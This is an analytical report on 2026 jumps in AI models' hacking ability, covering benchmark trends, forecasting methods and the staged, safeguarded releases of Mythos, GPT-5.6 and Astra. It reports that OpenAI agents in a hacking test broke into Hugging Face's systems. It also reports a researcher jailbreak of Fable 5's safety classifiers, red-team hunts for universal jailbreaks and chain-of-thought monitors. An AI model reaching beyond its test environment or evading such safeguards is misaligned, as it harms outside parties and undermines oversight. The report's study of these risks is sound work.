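AISI interpreted the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a similar way, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. On AISI's hardest set of short hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 had succeeded in 52.4%. AISI saw a second general model reaching this level as a sign that attack skills were a by-product of broader progress.

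The by-product claim would explain why a second company reached the same level, but so would both companies adding security tasks to their training. The second company also matched an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, not the April version. Epoch AI found that the April version was much better than GPT-5.5 at exploit development, so similar general progress did not give the two companies equal skill at the task that caused the most concern.

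Mythos Preview was roughly five months ahead of trend on Anthropic's combined score for general ability. It scored about 5.8 points above the trend line for the company's earlier models, which had been rising by about 13.6 points a year. On Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks, it was an estimated seven months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

The model's lead in hacking was similar to its lead in general ability, which is consistent with its hacking skill being a by-product of general improvement. If Anthropic had trained heavily for hacking, we might expect a much larger lead on the cyber index. But this is only mild support for the by-product explanation, because the confidence interval is wide and the two trends use different tests and different sets of models.

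The evidence from OpenAI's specialist models is mixed. GPT-5.5-Cyber clearly beat the general model on ExploitGym, but GPT-5.6-Cyber did so on only one of two exploit benchmarks.

"Not explicitly trained" could mean several things. Any model trained on public code and web pages is exposed to information about software flaws, including published exploits. A developer might also include some security problems among thousands of coding tasks without aiming to build a model that can hack. In the cybersecurity chapter of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic neither describes training on such problems nor rules it out.

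Several kinds of evidence could settle the matter:

- Anthropic could publish how many of its reinforcement learning tasks involved finding or exploiting flaws. A large number would refute the strong version of the claim.
- A developer could train two copies of a model, one with security material and one without. If the second copy wrote exploits nearly as well, the claim would be in good shape.
- Tests of many checkpoints would show whether exploit scores rose along with coding scores, or only after a particular set of tasks entered training.
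- Outside researchers could compare coding and exploit scores across many companies' models. A model far above the general pattern would probably have had specialised training.

The controlled comparison would be the most convincing, but it would be expensive at full scale. Epoch AI's two versions of Mythos Preview show why the checkpoints would also be useful. Exploit development improved considerably between the two versions, and the public does not know what training happened in between.

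Until there is better evidence, developers deciding on a release should assume that the claim may be true. They therefore shouldn't skip testing a model for hacking ability just because hacking wasn't in the training plan.

### When a gradual gain is sudden for users

An attacker needs a working attack, so steady progress towards one can have little effect until it works. Cheng and colleagues distinguish three stages by what each allows. A proof of concept shows that a flaw exists and that an input can reach it. An exploit primitive gives the attacker a new ability, such as reading restricted memory. Only a complete exploit combines such abilities to run the attacker's own code.

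Every model tested on ExploitBench could trigger the flaws. Only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress with primitives inside V8's sandbox. Mythos Preview could also escape the sandbox for more than half of the flaws. Each stage shows up as progress on a graph, but an attacker stuck inside the sandbox still can't take over the rest of the process.

The need for reliability can create another threshold. An attacker may get only one try, because a failed attempt can crash the program and alert its owner. For one V8 flaw from 2023, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build ExploitBench, had discussed the approach it used with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

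Epoch AI makes a related point about attacks, which require both finding a flaw and exploiting it. Suppose a model finds a usable flaw in 60% of programs but can exploit only 1% of those flaws, so it can attack 0.6% of programs. Raising the discovery rate to 90% would increase that share to only 0.9%, while raising the exploitation rate to 50% instead would increase it to 30%. Years of improvement in finding flaws could therefore make little difference to attackers until models also got better at exploiting them.

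*5 Takes on Mythos*, an essay on the model's policy implications, calls this a "dangerous threshold effect". Cyber risk from AI had been building for several years, but people could reasonably point out that the evidence came from benchmarks and that real attacks were rare. The essay argues that such reassurances sound sensible until they stop being true. It warns that the same could happen with biological weapons, where the harm may be harder to undo.

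The threshold depends on the user's skill, though. A partial exploit is useless to someone who can't finish it, but it may save a skilled attacker days of work. For experts, who could already guide Opus 4.6 to a working exploit in the FreeBSD case, the change may have been fairly gradual. It was sharpest for the much larger group who couldn't supply the missing steps.

### Does gradual progress give warning?

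If an underlying skill improves smoothly, a developer can in principle anticipate a dangerous ability while complete successes are still rare. In the Firefox test, for example, Opus 4.6 almost never finished an exploit, but its partial successes showed that it was partway to doing so.

AISI had tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, and it describes Mythos Preview as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Anyone following AISI's tests should have expected models to write exploits eventually.

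They could easily have been surprised by the date. Wei and colleagues found that loss improved smoothly even where abilities jumped sharply, but they could not use it to predict the model size at which an ability would appear. A smooth measure is useful as a warning only if someone knows the value at which the ability appears. Du and colleagues could identify a loss of 2.2 as the threshold because some of their models had already passed it.

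Partial progress can also go unseen because no suitable test exists yet. Cheng and colleagues say no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. ExploitBench came out in the following weeks, and its step-by-step scoring would have been well suited to showing partial progress.

Even a well-measured trend can change. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months for hacking tasks, and in February it revised that to 4.7 months. The newer estimate looked solid, since leaving out any one model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but the next models still exceeded the trend.

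Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that its misalignment assessment is limited partly because relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

Gradual progress therefore gives good warning that an ability is coming, but much poorer warning of when it will arrive. Based on Epoch AI's index, for example, a developer that had used the earlier trend in cyber benchmarks to time its safeguards would have expected a model like Mythos Preview about seven months later than it arrived.

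## Could these jumps have been forecast?

A forecast can be right about the direction of progress but wrong about when an ability will arrive or how large the step will be. AISI's trend in hacking skill, for example, correctly predicted improvement, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored well above it.

### How AISI draws its trend

AISI takes a set of short hacking tasks, such as breaking into a web application, and labels each with the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Each model then attempts the tasks with a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI works out the model's 80% time horizon from its success rates.

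To get a trend, AISI takes the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year if d is 8 months, and 5.9-fold if d is 4.7 months.

AISI's November 2025 estimate of 8 months was public, since the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gave the same figure. AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months was internal, so anyone planning from public figures when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April was probably using the slower trend.

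A rough calculation suggests that both trend lines were too low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025 with a horizon of 16 minutes. Doubling every 8 months would bring that to about 28 minutes by April 2026, and doubling every 4.7 months would bring it to about 42 minutes. AISI later put the leading models at roughly two hours with the same token limit, nearly three times the higher figure. The true gap is probably smaller, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking when it came out and both lines should start somewhat higher.

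The size of the gap is uncertain for other reasons too. AISI's longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and AISI has timed few people on the six tasks that take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth after AISI removed the token limit, so the tasks were too short to show where either model would start to fail. AISI also had few models to fit the curve to, although leaving out any one of them changed the February estimate little.

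These limits cast more doubt on the size of the break than on whether it happened. AISI says that its curve is not a prediction, so calling the result a failed forecast is a little unfair, but people who need to plan have little else to extrapolate from.

The break was much less visible in software engineering. AISI used METR's results to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. That small change could mean the model was close to the software trend, or that METR's estimate for the model was too imprecise to show a departure from it.

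### What larger budgets reveal early

In the summer, AISI repeated its analysis with up to 50 million tokens per task and found a steeper trend. With the larger token budget, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, a sixfold gain equal to about a year of progress at one doubling every 4.7 months. Testing today's model with a very large budget may therefore reveal some of the abilities a later model will have with an ordinary one.

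Tests with large token budgets are expensive, so AISI is working on ways to predict their results from cheaper runs. It has found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task is roughly proportional to the time a person needs, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. By this rule, a task that takes a person 20 hours needs between 8 and 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. Testers can use the rule to judge whether a model failed because it lacked ability or because it had too few tokens.

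The rule is only approximate. It implies that a one-hour task typically takes millions of tokens, yet Mythos Preview solved tasks of eight hours or more with at most 2.5 million. A forecast based on typical token use would have put those tasks beyond the model's token budget.

### Epoch AI's combined index

Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI depends less on any single set of tasks, because it combines about fifteen benchmarks into one scale. The approach comes from exam design, where it is called item response theory. In a simple version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

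score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty would score 50%. Fitting all the results together gives each model one ability score, so Epoch AI can compare models that did not take exactly the same tests.

Epoch AI then drew a straight line through the best scores since early 2025. A model's lead in months is

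lead = (model's score − trend score on its release date) / (monthly rise of the trend)

On this measure, Epoch AI put the April version of Mythos Preview 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Both intervals lie above zero, so both models probably beat the trend, but the size of each lead is uncertain.

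A seven-month lead on AISI's trend of one doubling every 4.7 months would make the model's horizon about 2.8 times as long as expected, which is close to the gap in the rough calculation above. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch AI's index includes AISI's tests.

The index also involves some difficult choices. Most of its benchmarks measure exploit development, and only one focuses explicitly on defence. Some score a single attempt, while others give credit for at least one success in 8, 12 or 16 attempts. Epoch AI also had to estimate what share of the software flaws in ExploitGym can lead to code execution, though the results changed little for any estimate of 50% or more.

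Epoch AI built the index after the jump, which is a bigger problem for forecasting. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and Anthropic's smart-contract test. Testers did not have ExploitBench or ExploitGym when Anthropic announced the model. The seven-month figure is a good estimate of how surprising the model was, but it doesn't show that anyone could have made the same forecast in March.

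### Looking for rare successes

A trend line extrapolates from past scores. Another approach is to give a current model many attempts at a task it almost always fails, and look for occasional successes. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.6 wrote a full exploit in 0.8% of its attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − (1 − 0.008)^100 ≈ 55%

The chance is about 8% with ten attempts and about 87% with 250. A tester would need around 370 attempts for a 95% chance.

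The formula fails when success depends on which problem the model gets. Suppose a browser has 50 known flaws, and a model can exploit only one of them, succeeding in 40% of its attempts. Its average success rate across all 50 flaws is again 0.8%, but the chance of seeing a success depends on how the tester divides the attempts among them.

| How the tester divides 100 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
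|---|---|
| Independent attempts, each with a 0.8% chance | 55% |
| 2 attempts at each of the 50 flaws | 64% |
| 5 attempts at each of 20 randomly chosen flaws | 37% |
| 100 attempts at one randomly chosen flaw | 2% |

A tester looking for early signs should therefore try many different problems before repeating any. Attempts also stop being independent if the model learns from earlier failures or keeps making the same mistake.

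A rare success shows that an ability exists, but not how soon such successes will become common. On ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Opus models stayed at or below 1.5% for three releases before Opus 5 reached 30.2%. Someone who expected a jump in the next release after each low score would have been wrong at least twice.

The warning can also come too late. Anthropic's staff began using an early Mythos Preview in the same month the company released Opus 4.6. Even if someone had understood at once what Opus 4.6's rare exploits meant, the next model was only weeks away or already in use.

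### Predicting a larger model from smaller ones

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, used rare successes to make numerical forecasts. They gave a model the same question repeatedly until it had succeeded once or twice, or had reached a limit of up to 100,000 attempts. If it needed K attempts to get r successes, they estimated its success rate as r/K. This method can measure rates far too small for an ordinary test to detect.

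The team trained two series of language models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters. On several tasks, the success rate followed a simple law,

success rate = e^(−c × N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants for the task. They fitted the law to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the 2.4-billion-parameter model. One version of the method fitted a separate curve to each question, and the other fitted a single curve to the whole test.

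| Task | Actual success rate | Predicted, one curve per question | Predicted, one curve per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (first series) | 5.99% | 5.99% | 6.55% |
| Writing code (second series) | 4.28% | 4.40% | 5.19% |
| Reasoning about dates | 0.346% | 0.352% | 0.377% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.261% | 0.311% | 0.238% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the result in the first row, where the error is only 0.05% of the true value. The other predictions are less accurate but still good. For the film task, the prediction was 19% too high with separate curves and 9% too low with a single curve. Even the less accurate of these was useful, because the task had been a standard example of emergence.

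The test was much easier than forecasting a commercial model generation. The largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest and used the same training recipe. It still failed at least 94% of the time on every task, so the team did not show that the law can predict a rise from rare to frequent success.

As a made-up example for Firefox, suppose a model before Opus 4.6 had succeeded in 0.1% of attempts, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 0.8%, and each new generation multiplies N by the same amount. The law would then predict 3.4% for the next model and 9.4% for the one after. Reaching Mythos Preview's 72% would take more than seven generations. The forecast would have correctly predicted an improvement but greatly underestimated its size, perhaps because more than model size changes between commercial generations.

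The law also failed on some of Hu and colleagues' own tasks. They tried eight whose examples deliberately broke familiar patterns. On five, success grew faster than the law predicts, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes had no successes even in 100,000 attempts. The team could fit curves to the accelerating results afterwards but did not predict them.

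Some researchers suggest that a model may have several internal mechanisms for the same task, with a stronger one taking over as the model grows. They tested this only loosely. If they are right, results from smaller models could reflect the weaker mechanism and give little idea of what the stronger one will do.

Jumps that come from compounding should be easier to predict. Hu and colleagues proved that if every step of a task follows their law, success on the whole task grows more slowly than the law would imply. Progress on the easy steps helps at first, but the hardest step eventually limits the result. A tester can identify the hardest step by measuring each step separately.

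Cost is another obstacle for hacking tests. At AISI's average of about $10 a run, 100,000 attempts at one task would cost about $1 million. The method also doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide small improvements.

Other methods have a mixed record too. According to Hu and colleagues, OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted some of GPT-4's task results using less than a ten-thousandth of its computing power. OpenAI did not publish the method and said that some abilities remained unpredictable. Berti and colleagues describe later work that uses proxy tasks, which are simpler tests whose results correlate with later success on harder ones. It found emergent abilities harder to predict than other abilities, but not impossible to predict.

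### Forecasts before April 2026

In June 2025, the researcher Sean Peters made one of the earliest estimates of the trend in AI hacking ability. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) estimated that the 50% time horizon was doubling about every five months and stood at 6 minutes for the best models. He acknowledged that he had given each model only one attempt per task and had relied heavily on AI to estimate human times. He also acknowledged that all his longer tasks came from hacking competitions, which test a narrow part of real attacks.

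Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, later ran a similar study with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, close to Peters's estimate. But the study put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours, while Peters's trend would have predicted only about 18 minutes for February 2026.

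Most of that gap probably comes from differences between the tests. Extending Lyptus's trend back to June 2025 gives a horizon of a little over an hour, about 11 times Peters's figure. At one doubling every five months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. Two groups can therefore agree on how fast models are improving but disagree by more than a year on when models will be able to do a task of a given length.

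There were also signs that progress was speeding up. Peters noted in November 2025 that OpenAI's score on CVE-Bench, a set of known flaws in web applications, had risen from 40% to 80% since August. Its score on an internal set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% to 76%. In March 2026 AISI noted that success on a set of hard tasks run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had risen from near zero to roughly 60%. AISI also warned that ordinary test budgets might be too small to show how capable models had become.

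Someone who took these signs seriously could have expected the next models to beat the old trend. But none of these sources gave a date for when models would write exploits reliably, or predicted a rise like the one on Firefox.

### Forecasts since April 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. GPT-5.5 came out within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 finished AISI's 32-step network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview.

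That comparison used the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which made GPT-5.5 look relatively stronger than it was. Anthropic's estimate was still too long, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench by July, about three months after the announcement.

Forecasters can also use past delays to predict when other developers will catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models. If that delay held for Mythos Preview, an equally capable open model would appear between August and November 2026. AISI cautions against using its results this way, because the open models it tested had caught up only with models from before the April jumps. AISI had measured a delay of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the delay can change within a year.

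Some forecasts are too vague to score. According to The Decoder's article *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Logan Graham of Anthropic predicted that within a year Mythos would "probably look quite dumb" beside newer models. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29% of runs on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of complete simulated attacks, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Graham gave no test for "quite dumb", so these scores can't settle whether he was right.

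A clearer forecasting miss came in December. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder simulated company network. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had strong security controls and no planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both newer models succeeded in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

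Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. She quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who wrote that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is a sharp jump, although all the runs involved a single network.

Easier tests had given some warning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on Zero Energy but 27% on CyScenarioBench, so it could already complete some long attacks. Forecasters need tests of several difficulties because partial success on an easier test can show that a model is getting close to passing a harder one.

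Ranking tests by difficulty is not always simple, though. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, so these labels did not reflect how difficult the challenges were for that model. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, so its gain was largest on the easy challenges. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" tier.

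The autumn results make it less likely that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break from AISI's trend, because another large step followed within five months. They aren't enough to calculate a new doubling time, since a model that solves every run of one test could be slightly or far better than the test requires.

Time and cost can still show progress after the success rate reaches 100%. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

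The table scores the main forecasts and trends. It treats AISI's two trend lines as forecasts, although AISI did not intend them that way.

| Forecast or trend | Made | Direction | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters: horizon doubles about every 5 months | June 2025 | Right | Too late, but later tests differed | Too small, with the same caveat |
| AISI: horizon doubles every 8 months | November 2025 | Right | Too late | Too small |
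| AISI: horizon doubles every 4.7 months | February 2026 | Right | Too late | Too small |
| AISI: ordinary budgets may hide ability | March 2026 | Right | None given | None given |
| Anthropic: rivals need 6 to 18 months | April 2026 | Right | Too late | Not applicable |
| AISI: Zero Energy will last much longer | Before the first tests | Right | Too late | None given |

Every forecast on the list that implied a date put it too late. The list may exaggerate the pattern, because a test that lasts as long as its designers expected rarely gets reported. But the errors came from different organisations using different methods, so bad luck with one test can't explain them all.

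Part of the error with Zero Energy may come from the time it took to build. The Decoder reports a recent doubling time of 67 to 91 days for time horizons under AISI's smaller token budget. At that rate, time horizons grow between three and five times during five months of construction, so a test that is slightly too hard for models when its designers start work could be well within their ability by the time it is finished.

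## How were the models that jumped released?

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. Nine weeks later it released a model of the same class for general sale, with safeguards meant to block its use for hacking. Several later releases also went to selected users first, followed by a public version with limits on security work. The reasons for holding a model back varied, and twice the US government had a say in when the restriction ended.

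The best-known earlier case is GPT-2. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February 2019 it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Each step made more weights public, whereas in 2026 the developers kept the weights private and gradually gave more types of users access.

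### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but offered it only through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders fix their software before attackers had a similar model. The evidence for restricting it was the model's success at writing exploits and the thousands of zero-days it had already found in important software. The programme's 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

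Partners used the model through Anthropic's API or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, though Anthropic's credits covered much of the use. Anthropic also promised to donate $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic did not set a date for a wider release. It hoped to offer the same abilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse, but it did not define that condition with a test score.

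On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partner organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to around 200. Many worked in power, water, healthcare or communications, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

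The programme was still small compared with the need Anthropic described. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. It also expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the same 2 June announcement, Anthropic said that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described its new safeguards as robust enough. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch, so the last tests may have finished in that week, but it didn't explain in its announcements what had changed.

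Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which came out on the same day, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers watch for requests in sensitive areas. When they detect one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in Fable 5's place. Anthropic listed three such areas at launch:

- cybersecurity, including most steps of an attack as well as exploit development
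- biology and chemistry, where most requests went to the older model
- distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model

Sending a request to an older model frustrates the user less than refusing it. It also limits the harm if the older model answers, since Opus 4.8 rarely finished an exploit in the Firefox test. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests too. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes people using Fable 5 for spreadsheets or ordinary programming. A biologist or a security researcher would have triggered them far more often.

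The evidence for the safeguards was good but incomplete. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a brief testing period. Anthropic accepted that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them widely. To help catch them, it began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days.

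Anthropic gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards removed. It also planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. This trusted access is more precise than in Glasswing's first stage, because each group gets only the restricted abilities it needs.

Computing capacity also affected the release. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions only until 22 June and planned to charge for use after that until it had enough capacity. Limits like this one are not safety measures, even when a developer announces them alongside safety measures.

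Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly Anthropic's position had changed. In April, the company held that no existing safeguards were good enough for this class of model, and in June it released such a model to the public. The change looks less abrupt if we consider which abilities were released. The public could use most of what the new model could do, but only partners could use the exploit writing that had caused the alarm.

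### The fallback that users could not see

Anthropic had promised to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered for Fable 5. But according to its system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety, some requests about advanced AI development went to a weaker model without notice. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the protests from AI researchers that followed.

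Some of them objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a company worried about AI speeding up its own development should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else have it. Anthropic kept the restriction, citing its ban on using Claude to build competing systems and the risk of helping foreign adversaries.

On 10 June, a day after the launch, Anthropic said it would no longer hide these fallbacks and would give API users a reason for each refusal. It apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff".

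The secrecy would also have made outside tests less reliable. A researcher comparing Fable 5 with an older model on AI development tasks could have unknowingly tested a weaker model and so underestimated the jump. With a visible fallback, the researcher can at least discard the affected results.

### The June order

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a US government order that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order used export controls, which usually restrict what companies may send abroad, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that it also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

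The order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

The government gave no details of its concern in the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider and a large investor in the company. The researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* also mentions warnings from other companies.

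Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass had not given access to any of the abilities that made the Mythos models unusual.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but at least one outside expert agreed. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that publicly available models didn't already pose (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Neither check rules out that someone could have developed the technique into a more serious jailbreak, which may be what worried officials.

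The order affected defenders as well as possible attackers. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders from international partners and foreign staff at US companies.

The restrictions ended in two steps. In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations. Lutnick credited Anthropic with significant progress in addressing the risks but did not mention Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) also describes the letter.

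So Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who the users were, because they could approve a short list of US companies but not millions of unknown customers. It makes less sense as a response to Amazon's report about a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, because Mythos 5 did not have those safeguards.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 worldwide the next day, after 19 days without public access. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce. Glasswing partners outside the approved US group waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

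To get this result, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 flag more harmless requests during routine programming. Researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, it is unclear why the old safeguards had justified a shutdown.

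Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with computing power for the government's tests. The company began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do what it unlocked.

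### GPT-5.6 Sol and the approved customers

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI had planned a broad release but started with a small group of partners at the government's request.

OpenAI restricted GPT‑5.6 Sol even though the model was below the company's Critical capability threshold, according to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, the model found flaws and built parts of an exploit, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI still thought the model's broader improvement and the limits of the tests justified a phased release with stronger safeguards.

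About 20 customers had access at first. O'Brien reports that the administration had to approve them, while OpenAI said in its announcement only that it had told the government they were participating. The company complied but argued that such a process should not become the default because it kept the best tools from users and defenders.

Terra was also restricted, although OpenAI described it as competitive with GPT-5.5, the company's previous flagship. If the aim was to control a jump in ability, restricting Terra achieved little, unless its hacking skills had risen much more than its general performance.

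Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained to the press that officials were deciding company by company who could use the newest model, with no law or oversight governing the choice. OpenAI argued that temporarily limiting access was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

GPT-5.6 launched publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Quartz (2026) reports that the administration had approved the launch. CAISI had carried out further tests first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*. The public record does not show what those tests found, so it is hard to tell whether the 13-day wait reduced any risk.

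### Astra, from a warning to a release

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve the security of its training systems. The pause included part of GPT-6 Astra's training, although Astra was not involved in the break-in.

Astra produced strong results in coding and hacking tests. By the evening of 6 August, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

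Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, moved tests into isolated environments and strengthened the protection of the model's weights. It also set up monitors for every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. These monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts, and can interrupt risky activity.

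Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, 25 days after the warning. If it had waited for confirmation before tightening security, staff would have kept using a Critical model for most of a month under rules designed for weaker ones. Acting early delayed development somewhat. OpenAI held back its larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra for longer than the original two weeks, and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

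While Astra waited, OpenAI released a different security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, on 10 August under new rules for Daybreak, its trusted access programme. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes two tiers. Members of Daybreak Blue got GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber restrictions, mainly for defensive work. Members of Daybreak Red could use GPT-5.6-Cyber to confirm that exploits worked and to do more advanced research.

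According to The Next Web, OpenAI held back Astra because it could not rule out that the model was Critical. It released GPT-5.6-Cyber, another powerful hacking model, which it had rated one level lower, at High. Daybreak members had to prove their identity, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about how they would use the models. From 1 September, each individual account also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful.

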